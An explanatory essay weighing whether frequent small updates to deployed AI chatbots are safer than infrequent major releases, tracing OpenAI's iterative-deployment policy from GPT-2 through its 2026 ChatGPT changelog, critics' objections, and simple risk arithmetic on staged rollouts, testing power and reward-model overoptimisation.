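# Whether frequent small updates to AI models are safer than infrequent major releases

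## What changes when a deployed AI model is updated?

Developers keep changing the models behind AI chatbots and agents after releasing them to the public. They can make large changes rarely or small ones often. Most do some of both under a policy called iterative deployment, in which they release AI systems in steps and use what they learn from each step to shape the next. The dispute is over how large and how frequent the steps should be. Supporters of frequent updates argue that small, reversible changes reveal problems early. Critics respond that frequently sending lightly tested changes to hundreds of millions of people creates more chances for harm and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

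ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, consists of several parts, and OpenAI can change one without changing the others. Both sides of the debate tend to talk about "the model" as if it were a single object.

### The layers of a deployed model

The base model is the bottom layer of the system, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It provides most of the system's knowledge and raw ability. Training a new one is slow and expensive, so a new base model usually arrives under a new version name. One outward sign of a new base model is a change in the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. OpenAI's public changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, lists a new cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.2, which the company introduced in December 2025.

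The developer then post-trains the base model by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people, or other models, rate highly. This stage largely determines how the model behaves, including its tone, what it refuses, how readily it agrees with the user, and when it searches the web. For instance, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise signs of emotional distress more accurately, with guidance from mental health experts. Post-training adjusts the same network that produces all of the model's behaviour, so a change aimed at tone may also change other behaviour unintentionally.

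The system prompt is a set of standing plain-text instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. The developer can edit it without training the model and can easily restore the old wording. In May 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026 it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system instructions to make the model's default personality more conversational.

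Default settings determine how the product uses the model. An important one is reasoning effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI calls this thinking time. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies, and lowered a third level, Extended, by mistake. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had picked that level got less thinking than they had chosen, even though the model's name hadn't changed. Another default determines which model receives a question. Until December 2025, ChatGPT automatically sent some free users' questions to a slower reasoning model. After OpenAI ended this practice, a free user who asked the same hard question again could get a quicker but shallower answer.

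The last component is the serving software, which runs the model on servers, assembles the text it reads and delivers its reply. Some changes to this software are repairs. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a rise in streaming errors that affected GPT-5.2 Thinking. Other changes affect the information the model receives. An upgrade to ChatGPT's memory in June changed which facts about a user the product keeps, and an August update gave it better information about the user's local time. The serving software also includes safety monitors. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI added monitoring that can pause a conversation when an agent may have misread its instructions.

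OpenAI seldom identifies in its changelog which layer an update changed. The entry for 22 January 2026 is unusual in having "System Prompt" in its title. In the entry for 28 May, OpenAI promises more readable answers with fewer bullet points, which a developer could achieve through post-training, a new prompt, or both.

### The vocabulary of releases

Most of the terms for these changes come from ordinary software engineering.

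| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-place update | A change to a model that users already have, under the same product or model name | On 28 May 2026 OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant and kept the name |
| Major release | A new model generation or version, which the developer announces as such and usually tests and documents at length | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Snapshot | A fixed, dated version of a model that does not change after release | The version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that OpenAI deployed around the start of June 2025 |
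| Regression | A change that makes the model worse at something it did acceptably before | The accidental cut to Extended thinking in January 2026 |
| Rollback | Returning users to the previous version | OpenAI withdrew that o4-mini snapshot within a week, after automated monitors detected more content flags |
| Staged rollout | Giving a new version to a small share of users first and widening the share if nothing goes wrong | GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations before general release |
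| A/B test | A comparison in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one | A random tenth of users get shorter thinking time, and the developer compares their ratings with everyone else's |
| Release gate | A test or review that a new version must pass before it ships | A rule that no version ships until it passes a fixed set of safety evaluations |

The A/B example is hypothetical, but OpenAI says it adjusts default thinking time based on "ongoing experiments" on the tradeoff between answer quality and speed.

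Before a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a major release, OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and attacking its own safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July 2026, after staggering the rollout at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A major release normally comes with a system card, the developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. By contrast, the changelog entry for the in-place update of 16 March 2026 is one sentence long. It says that OpenAI had improved the tone of follow-ups and cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI may still have tested the update at length, but the entry gives no information about testing that a reader could check.

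Snapshots matter most to companies that build products on a model through its API, the interface that outside software uses to send it requests. A company that has tested its product against a snapshot can expect the model to stay the same. If the company instead uses a name that always points to the latest version, the model may change after testing. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant available to developers as "chat-latest". The update of 28 May reached the API as well as ChatGPT.

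### Twelve changes in twelve months

Between 6 December 2025 and 5 December 2026, OpenAI announced about a dozen changes to the model ChatGPT uses when people do not pick one. The dates below up to August come from the changelog already cited, and the 7 October entry comes from a later edition of it, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The 29 October entry comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's notices. For the last item, MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that GPT-6.2 Sol had come to ChatGPT's Chat tab, and Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) described it as tuned for everyday conversation.

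| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes the default | New version |
| 22 Jan 2026 | New system prompt; more conversational | In-place |
| 10 Feb | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured in tone | In-place |
| 3 Mar | GPT-5.3 Instant; fewer caveats and dead ends | New version |
| 16 Mar | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases | In-place |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | New version |
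| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant gives shorter, plainer answers | In-place |
| 24 Jun | GPT-5.5 Instant follows multi-part requests more reliably | In-place |
| 6 Aug | GPT-5.6 Luna for free and Go users, a revised GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro | New version |
| 7 Oct | GPT-6 Sol for paid plans; GPT-6 Luna for free and Go from the next day | New version |
| 29 Oct | GPT-6 becomes more concise and less flattering for free, Go and signed-out users | In-place |
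| 23 Nov | A version of GPT-6.2 Sol arrives in the Chat tab | New version |

Half of these are new versions and half are in-place updates. The gaps between them range from 13 to 62 days and average about a month. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default for about three months, and OpenAI revised it twice in that time, so someone who used it in July was using the third variant with that name. In August, OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat but not for its agent products, Work and Codex, so the same name then referred to two different models.

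The count of twelve changes to the default model is a judgement call. It would be eleven without the November change, which could be left out because a new model in the Chat tab is not necessarily everyone's default. It would be much higher if it included changes to memory, thinking time, and the smaller fallback models people get when they run out of messages. Free and paying users have also had different defaults since August, and the October update did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

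Users have little say in these changes. Paying subscribers could keep using GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after it was replaced, but CIO&Leader pointed out that free users could not. Conversations started on a retired model continue on its successor, and OpenAI warns that the outputs may differ.

Major releases have sped up as well. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 came about a year after GPT-5 but only two months after GPT-5.6. It is therefore hard to find a leading developer that still makes infrequent major releases to compare with those that make frequent small updates.

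Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes somewhat closer. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by May NDTV named Opus 4.7 as the rival to OpenAI's new default. Anthropic thus had a new flagship roughly every three months, while ChatGPT had a new default model roughly every two. The comparison is loose because Opus was a model for paying customers, and the version numbers don't reflect any changes Anthropic made to prompts, settings and serving software between releases.

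### Four meanings of "safer"

Whether monthly updates are safer than yearly ones depends on what "safer" means. People who debate this use the word in at least four ways, often without saying which, and the answer may differ for each.

"Safer" most naturally means fewer harmful faults per year. A developer that ships twelve small updates a year has twelve chances to introduce a fault, while a developer with one annual release has one, but each small update changes less and may be less likely to break anything. The number of releases alone therefore doesn't show which approach causes fewer faults. A simple count of faults also ignores severity, since it would treat the January cut to thinking time the same as an update that led a model to encourage a suicidal user.

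That is a reason to care about exposure, which is the number of people or tasks a fault affects multiplied by how long it stays in service. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes that model as the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". For every hundred million users, a fault that affects one person in 10,000 reaches 10,000 people. If the developer had caught it when only 1% of users had the new version, it would have reached 100. So a developer with many faults can still do less damage than a developer with few, if it finds them quickly and releases each update to a small group first. Frequent updates don't guarantee either practice, and a major release can also go out in stages.

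"Safer" can also mean easier to recover from. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty o4-mini snapshot in under a week, although the fault had already reached the public. That April, it had reversed a GPT-4o update within days because the model was too agreeable. Users lose little when a developer undoes a small update, but undoing a major release also removes every improvement that came with it, which gives the developer a motive to fix the new model instead. Recovery also depends on the old version still being available, and OpenAI generally removes a model from ChatGPT 90 days after its successor appears. Even when the old version is restored, that doesn't help someone who has already acted on bad advice from the new one.

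Finally, some critics mean that it should be clear who is responsible for a harm: which change caused it, who approved that change, and what they knew at the time. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant gave someone dangerous advice in the last week of June 2026. An investigator would first have to establish whether the 24 June update had reached that person's account, then what the system prompt, thinking time and stored memories were that day. With a major release that has a system card, the investigator at least has a document to hold the developer to. A small update could be easier to investigate because it leaves fewer possible causes, provided the developer recorded exactly what it changed and when each user received it.

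## Who argues for frequent small releases, and who objects?

OpenAI made the best-known public case for releasing AI in small steps, which grew out of a model that the company at first declined to release in full. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). GPT-2 could write a page of coherent text, although it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

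Three months later OpenAI adopted a plan it called "staged release", in which it would publish increasingly large versions and leave people time after each one to study it and discuss its effects. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, or about one every three months. Before publishing the second size, the company considered how easily users could get coherent text out of it, how soon others might build something similar, and what evidence there was of real-world use. OpenAI found very little misuse, and gave that in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) as one of its reasons for publishing the two largest versions.

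Other researchers disagreed about whether the caution made sense. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the full model, though its author declined to say whether OpenAI should have. Some organisations followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI later reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had decided not to release the large GPT-2, and that the researchers behind GROVER, a similar model, had also held back their largest versions.

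Staged release differs from a staged rollout, in which all users eventually get the same version. With GPT-2, anyone could download each version as soon as OpenAI published it, and each version was bigger than the last. OpenAI couldn't take a version back once people had copied it. All the protection lay in the order of the sizes and the pauses between them, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes as an attempt to buy time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt. (Even that protection can fail. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before letting people download it, and the model leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts.)

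OpenAI gained the ability to reverse a release in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 only through its API and kept the model on its own servers. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it did this so that it could restrict access if someone found a harmful use, and so that the income would help pay for its research. It later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running copies on their own machines.

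Running the API also gave OpenAI a new argument for releasing models early. After two years, it reported that misuse often took forms other than those it had feared most. In 2023 it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. By 2024 it was defining iterative deployment as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" and helping society adjust.

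### Brockman's checkpoints

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, suggested releasing successive checkpoints of the same training run in April 2023, a month after the company launched GPT-4. Checkpoints are copies of a neural network that a developer saves at intervals during training, and a later one has usually learned a little more than an earlier one. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Brockman wrote that such releases would give "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs", and he contrasted this with OpenAI's "historical approach of infrequent major model upgrades".

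OpenAI president Greg Brockman worried that developers would wrongly predict what a model will do, and thought that "early and frequent contact with reality" would expose those errors. He described one of his own in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026. Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use the product. Brockman didn't expect the public to love GPT-3.5, the model behind it, partly because OpenAI's staff already had GPT-4 and could see only the older model's flaws. His mistake was about popularity rather than danger, but it suggests that 200 paid testers can be a poor guide to what the public will do.

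Successive checkpoints would differ from most of the in-place updates that ChatGPT users now receive. Neighbouring checkpoints share the same data and training method, and differ mainly in how far the training has gone. ChatGPT's updates mostly change how the model talks, through post-training, a new system prompt or both. A raw checkpoint would also need its own post-training before the public could use it, which could introduce differences unrelated to the checkpoint. Brockman called the continuum easy to create, but each model would also need proper testing, so more releases would mean more testing. OpenAI's changelog seldom specifies which part of the system changed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company ever adopted the idea.

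### A continuous world

OpenAI gave its fullest defence of iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. In the first, "discontinuous" world, a developer can only practise for the jump by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the second, "continuous" world, each system is a reasonable guide to the next, so a developer learns how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

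OpenAI's and Brockman's statements combine three claims that need separating, because they support different release policies.

The argument that most directly favours frequent small updates is that small differences are easier to check. If a new version closely resembles the old one, most of what the developer knows about the old one should still hold, and there are fewer places to look when something goes wrong. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported a version of this argument from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, since some of its new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. The argument also depends on small changes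 in training producing small changes in behaviour, which post-training does not guarantee.

The claim that real use reveals what tests miss is a reason to release a model and watch it closely, but it doesn't help much in deciding how often to change the model. A model that stays the same for a year still gets a year of real use. Frequent updates let a developer act sooner on what it learns, but they leave less time to observe each version. If a fault takes three months of use to show up and the developer changes the model every month, the fault will appear two or three versions later, when it is harder to trace.

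OpenAI also claims that society adapts better to gradual change. Suppose that AI ability grows by twelve units in a year. With a single release in December, people get all twelve at once, while with monthly releases they get one unit at a time, starting in January. This helps schools, employers and security teams that need time to prepare. But the advantage comes entirely from the smaller steps in ability. When OpenAI cut down on ChatGPT's teaser phrases in March 2026, society had no new ability to adapt to. Of the six in-place updates to ChatGPT's default model in the past year, five mainly concerned tone or length. If anything, such changes may make adaptation slightly harder, since people who are used to one version have to get used to the next.

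Frequent releases also help less if they come with faster progress. If competition doubles yearly growth to twenty-four units, each monthly step doubles, and people have twice as much to absorb in the same year. They also need time between steps. GPT-2's steps came about three months apart, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* puts the time needed for substantial research into a system's social effects at several weeks, months or sometimes years. ChatGPT's default model now changes about once a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, framed the argument in terms of ability when he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability". Someone could agree with that completely and still want ChatGPT's in-place updates to be less frequent.

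### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped write the GPT-2 announcement. He praised most of OpenAI's 2025 statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, which it had used as its example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. According to Nolan, Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the launch already followed the policy that OpenAI now called new. He said none of the caution over GPT-2 rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

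OpenAI's 2019 documents support him. In the GPT-2 announcement and its May update, OpenAI wrote about spam, fake news, impersonation and how soon others would build similar models, but did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI as a reason for holding the model back.

OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it reworded the passage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the earlier version, in which the company called the old approach's caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the current text, OpenAI calls the caution "outsized" and writes that it "initially didn't release" the model. The new wording is more accurate and slightly less critical of the 2019 decision, but GPT-2 is still the example of the old thinking. A year later Altman gave a different history, calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in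 retrospect but crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He now roughly agrees with Brundage about where the policy came from, but still disagrees about whether there was anything to fear.

Brundage's bigger concern was the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was setting up a standard under which people who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". That standard would be especially weak against small updates, because a smaller change is likely to do less harm by itself and a worried employee would find it harder to gather strong evidence against it before it ships. Nearly every small update would pass, even if many of them together added up to something serious.

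Altman wrote in 2026 that minimising harm would mean erring on the side of caution under uncertainty and relaxing limits as evidence came in. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release. He didn't explain how this approach would apply to updates the company considers minor.

### Chaudhry on experimenting with the public

Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI's risks to humanity. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before the developer has fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it.

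The comparison with other industries goes too far, since websites and app makers run experiments on their users all the time. But Chaudhry is right that when a developer's tests miss a fault, somebody has to run into it before the developer can discover it. That is equally true of an annual release, so his objection doesn't favour rare updates over frequent ones, but it is a reason to keep the first group of users small. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group of testers tries a model before everyone else, in its statement. OpenAI had written that it might limit riskier models to trusted users or constrained settings, but only in the future.

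In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so the company should begin with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause or roll back deployment. It was describing a new model that only its own staff were using. Its notice of the March 2026 ChatGPT update doesn't mention releasing the update to a small group first.

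*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* goes further, proposing that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because testers who depend on the developer for access may be reluctant to publish unflattering results. Such a board might be able to handle four sizes of GPT-2 in nine months, but it would have a much harder time with twelve changes a year to a single product.

### Mowshowitz on sudden changes

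Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts more of OpenAI's case than the other critics do. He thinks releasing current models in steps does more good than harm, given proper precautions, but he objects to the assumption that progress will stay continuous. A new model can bring what he calls a phase change, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible past examples. He fears future phase changes most, because he thinks a new ability could defeat the safeguards and make their failure more dangerous at the same time.

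If he is right, a developer's experience with one version may be least useful for predicting the next just when the developer most needs to predict it. Frequent small releases would make some of these jumps smaller, but they could also make people overconfident, because a long series of harmless updates looks like evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from GPT-2. Nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do, so the harmless outcome doesn't show that checking was a mistake. He concludes that releasing in steps is a good policy only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

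OpenAI had already conceded some of this in its 2025 statement, which called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and said a future model's risks might become unacceptable. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its coming model Astra until it had suitable safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. This partly meets Mowshowitz's condition. However, the warning about Astra came from OpenAI's internal tests, before any public release, so it is weak evidence that public use shows a developer when to stop.

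Brockman still sees a drawback to holding back. He told Stratechery that when developers tightly restrict models with strong hacking skills, defenders of computer systems lose time they could have spent finding and fixing weaknesses. He also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development, and that OpenAI was taking things "step by step in terms of pacing".

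### Does competition set the pace?

Several critics suspect that OpenAI would release this often even if doing so weren't safer. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on long-term risks until 2024, said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing. The Decoder read Altman's 2026 principles as partly a justification for business decisions. Mowshowitz considers iterative deployment "primarily a business case" and thinks it is essentially a coincidence that the safety case currently also supports it.

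OpenAI has been open about having a commercial motive since it started selling access to GPT-3. Such a motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it does make the pace of releases poor evidence of what developers believe to be safe. A company that saves its improvements for an annual release leaves its users with a worse product for months while its rivals ship theirs, so it would have a reason to update often even if it thought that doing so was somewhat more dangerous. Anthropic releases a new flagship Claude model every three months or so, but this doesn't show that the company regards frequent releases as a safety measure, and the timing of Google DeepMind's Gemini releases doesn't show whether Google does.

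AI companies sometimes accept delays despite competition. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security work in August 2026 had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. The longest gap of the past year between changes to ChatGPT's default model, 62 days from 6 August to 7 October, fell in the same period, although that may be a coincidence.

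## What does the arithmetic of risk say about small steps?

Much of this dispute depends on how likely a change is to do harm, how many people it reaches, and how much testing it gets. A simple mathematical model can show which of these quantities depend on how often a developer releases a new version. The numbers used here are illustrative and don't describe any real chatbot.

### Twelve changes, shipped together or apart

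Suppose a developer makes twelve changes to a model in a year, and each independently has a 3% chance of introducing a harmful fault. The chance that all twelve are harmless is 0.97¹², or about 69%, so the chance of at least one harmful fault is about 31%. That chance is the same whether the developer ships one change a month or all twelve in December, because the 3% applies to each change regardless of how many are released together.

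So the objection that monthly updates create twelve chances of harm a year instead of one is right only if the yearly release contains no more changes than a single monthly update. But some risk comes from the act of releasing. An engineer can enter a wrong setting, much as OpenAI lowered Extended thinking by mistake in January 2026. If each release has a 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in a year is 1% with a yearly release and about 11% with monthly releases.

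The 31% also depends on the changes being independent. If all twelve relied on the same set of human ratings, there might instead be a 3% chance that all were faulty and a 97% chance that none were. The expected number of faults is 0.36 a year in both cases (12 × 0.03).

Changes can also interfere with each other. A warmer tone and a longer memory may each be harmless alone, but together they might make the model too familiar with a lonely user. Twelve changes form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). A yearly release introduces all 66 on one day. With monthly releases, the second change adds one pair, the third adds two, and so on up to eleven for the twelfth, for the same total of 66. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful interaction, the chance of at least one is about 6% under either policy.

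Splitting a year's changes into monthly releases makes a fault easier to find. If a fault appears after a single yearly release, an investigator has 12 changes and 66 pairs of changes to consider. If it first appears after the twelfth monthly release, the investigator can start with the newest change and its pairings with the 11 earlier changes. This advantage shrinks if the fault takes longer than a month to show up.

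The 3% is what remains after the developer's own tests, and repeated attempts can make a bad version more likely to pass those tests. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, consider a developer that keeps submitting bad versions to a release gate that wrongly passes each one with probability η. The chance that at least one gets through in G attempts is 1 − (1 − η)^G. If η is 5%, the chance is 46% after twelve attempts and 92% after fifty. Because it depends on the number of attempts, a developer that reworks a rejected yearly release until it passes runs the same kind of risk.

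### How many people meet the fault

The harm from a fault is roughly its exposure (users times duration) multiplied by its severity. A staged rollout is meant to reduce the exposure.

Suppose a developer has 100 million daily users and a faulty update that gives one user in 100,000 seriously bad advice each day. Suppose also that the developer needs 300 cases to tell the fault from ordinary noise, however quickly they arrive, and then two more days to confirm the problem and roll back.

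| Share of users with the update | Cases per day | Days until 300 cases | Total cases before rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 500 |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 320 |

Starting with 1% of users prevents 86% of the cases. All of the prevented cases would have occurred during the two days of response time, because the first 300 cases happen whatever share of users has the update and only take longer to build up with a smaller share. The 1% stage also lasts 32 days, so a developer on a monthly schedule would have to ship the next update before it had finished checking this one. A 10% stage takes five days and still prevents 78% of the cases. A yearly schedule leaves far more time for such stages.

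Releasing an update to a small share of users first does little to catch rare faults. If an update harms one user in ten million per day, releasing it to 1% of a service's 100 million users for a week has only an even chance of producing even one case, and one case is unlikely to alarm anybody.

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, worked out how fast LinkedIn should widen a rollout, at a time when it was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. They scored risk as the size of a change's effect, multiplied by the share of traffic it affects and by the share of users who have it. They set a minimum value for both shares, so that a very damaging change counts as risky even when it reaches very few people. They argue that a slower rollout isn't always safer. A change that cuts revenue by 1% does more damage in two weeks at 10% of users than in two days at 50%. The first is equivalent to 1.4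 days at full rollout, and the second to one day. At 10% the loss is also too small for LinkedIn to detect, so the longer test loses more revenue without revealing the problem.

Xu and colleagues then applied their method to 484 past experiments. It would have stopped 9% of them at the 1% stage, 7% at the 5% and 10% stages, and another 13% only at 25%. The method was detecting shifts in business metrics, many of them probably intended, so these figures don't measure how often updates cause harm. But they are a good reason not to treat a week without detected problems at 1% as proof that an update is safe. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a later method that uses the data so far to set the size of each stage, widening the rollout only as fast as a chosen limit on risk allows.

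### The best number of releases

So far, splitting a release has made faults easier to find but not rarer. Small steps have a much bigger advantage if harm grows faster than step size.

Suppose the year's changes add up to six units, and a release of s units does s² units of harm. One release of six units does 36. Six releases of one unit do 1 each, or 6 in total. In general, if A is the harm from shipping everything at once, n equal releases do A/n. Each release also carries a fixed risk c, such as the chance of a wrong setting, whatever its size. The total is then

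cost = A/n + cn

The first term falls as releases become more frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at n = √(A/c). With A = 36 and c = 1, the best number is six.

| Releases per year | Harm from step size (A/n) | Fixed risk (cn) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 36 | 1 | 36 | 37 |

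With these numbers, releasing 36 times a year carries the same total risk as releasing once. The curve is flat near its lowest point, so a developer can get most of the benefit without knowing A and c precisely. A developer can also lower the curve by using better tools. If they cut the fixed risk of each release from 1 to a quarter, the best number of releases doubles to twelve a year and the total risk halves to 6.

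This argument assumes that harm grows with the square of step size. If harm grows in proportion to step size, splitting a change doesn't reduce the harm and each extra release adds c, so one release is best. If harm grows as step size to the power 1.1, the best number of releases is about three, which is less than 5% better than a single release.

One argument for the square goes as follows. A release with twice as many changes has about twice as many faults, and if engineers check the changes one at a time, each fault also takes about twice as long to find. Twice the faults for twice as long is four times the exposure. But this only works when the fault stays in service during the search. A developer that withdraws the whole release at the first sign of trouble limits the duration regardless of size, which brings harm back towards simple proportion. So a fast rollback weakens one of the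 main reasons for taking small steps. (The 66 pairs don't supply a reason for the square either, since they arise under both policies.)

Post-training offers some evidence for a squared loss. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so training too hard against it makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised GPT-3-style models against the smaller ones, and scored the answers with the large one. That score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

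When the system generated several answers and kept the one the small reward model rated highest, the true score followed

R = αd − βd²

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The loss grows with the square of the distance. If the developer covered the same distance in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model of the same quality each time, the loss would fall to βd²/k, which has the same form as A/n.

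Reinforcement learning, which changes the network itself, followed a gentler curve, R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds would improve the final score by βd log k. Going from one round to twelve adds about 2.5βd, while going from twelve to twenty-four adds only 0.7βd. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expected the rule to fail for very small steps. For methods that skip the separate reward model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a quadratic curve in d fits about as well as the logarithmic one.

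Keeping the constants the same requires enough new human ratings for every round. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A developer that can afford 12,000 comparisons a year and splits them into twelve separate batches of 1,000 would therefore learn almost nothing from any batch.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the splitting directly over four rounds, using a small open model and simulated human ratings. The damage from over-training shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, as models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early damage.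 These results support repeated feedback, but give much less support to building each update on the last.

The formula also depends on the developer being able to tell a small step from a large one. Sun and colleagues cite an AI agent for statistical testing whose false positive rate rose from 8% to 78% on one benchmark after its developers swapped one Claude model for another. The swap was a very small edit for the developers. But s has to measure the change in behaviour, which the developer may not know until after the test.

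### What a test can see

Small changes are also harder to test. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad and a developer wants to know whether an update has made that worse. It gives questions to both versions and compares the rates. The number of answers it needs from each version is about

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates of bad answers. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the developer needs about 7,700 answers per version. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%, it needs about 163,000. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

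If the developer can test only 7,700 answers per version in a year, it has an 80% chance of catching the half-point rise with one yearly release. With twelve monthly releases, it can test only about 640 answers per version each month, and its chance of catching a rise of that size in any one release falls to about one in eight. Small updates will probably also cause smaller rises. If the half-point rise is split equally across the twelve releases, the developer needs over 900,000 answers per version every month to catch a single month's rise.

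Automated tests are easy to repeat, so a developer may well be able to run all 7,700 every month. Expert testing is harder to repeat that often. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before previewing GPT-5.6, and a team that did this for every monthly update would have little time for other work.

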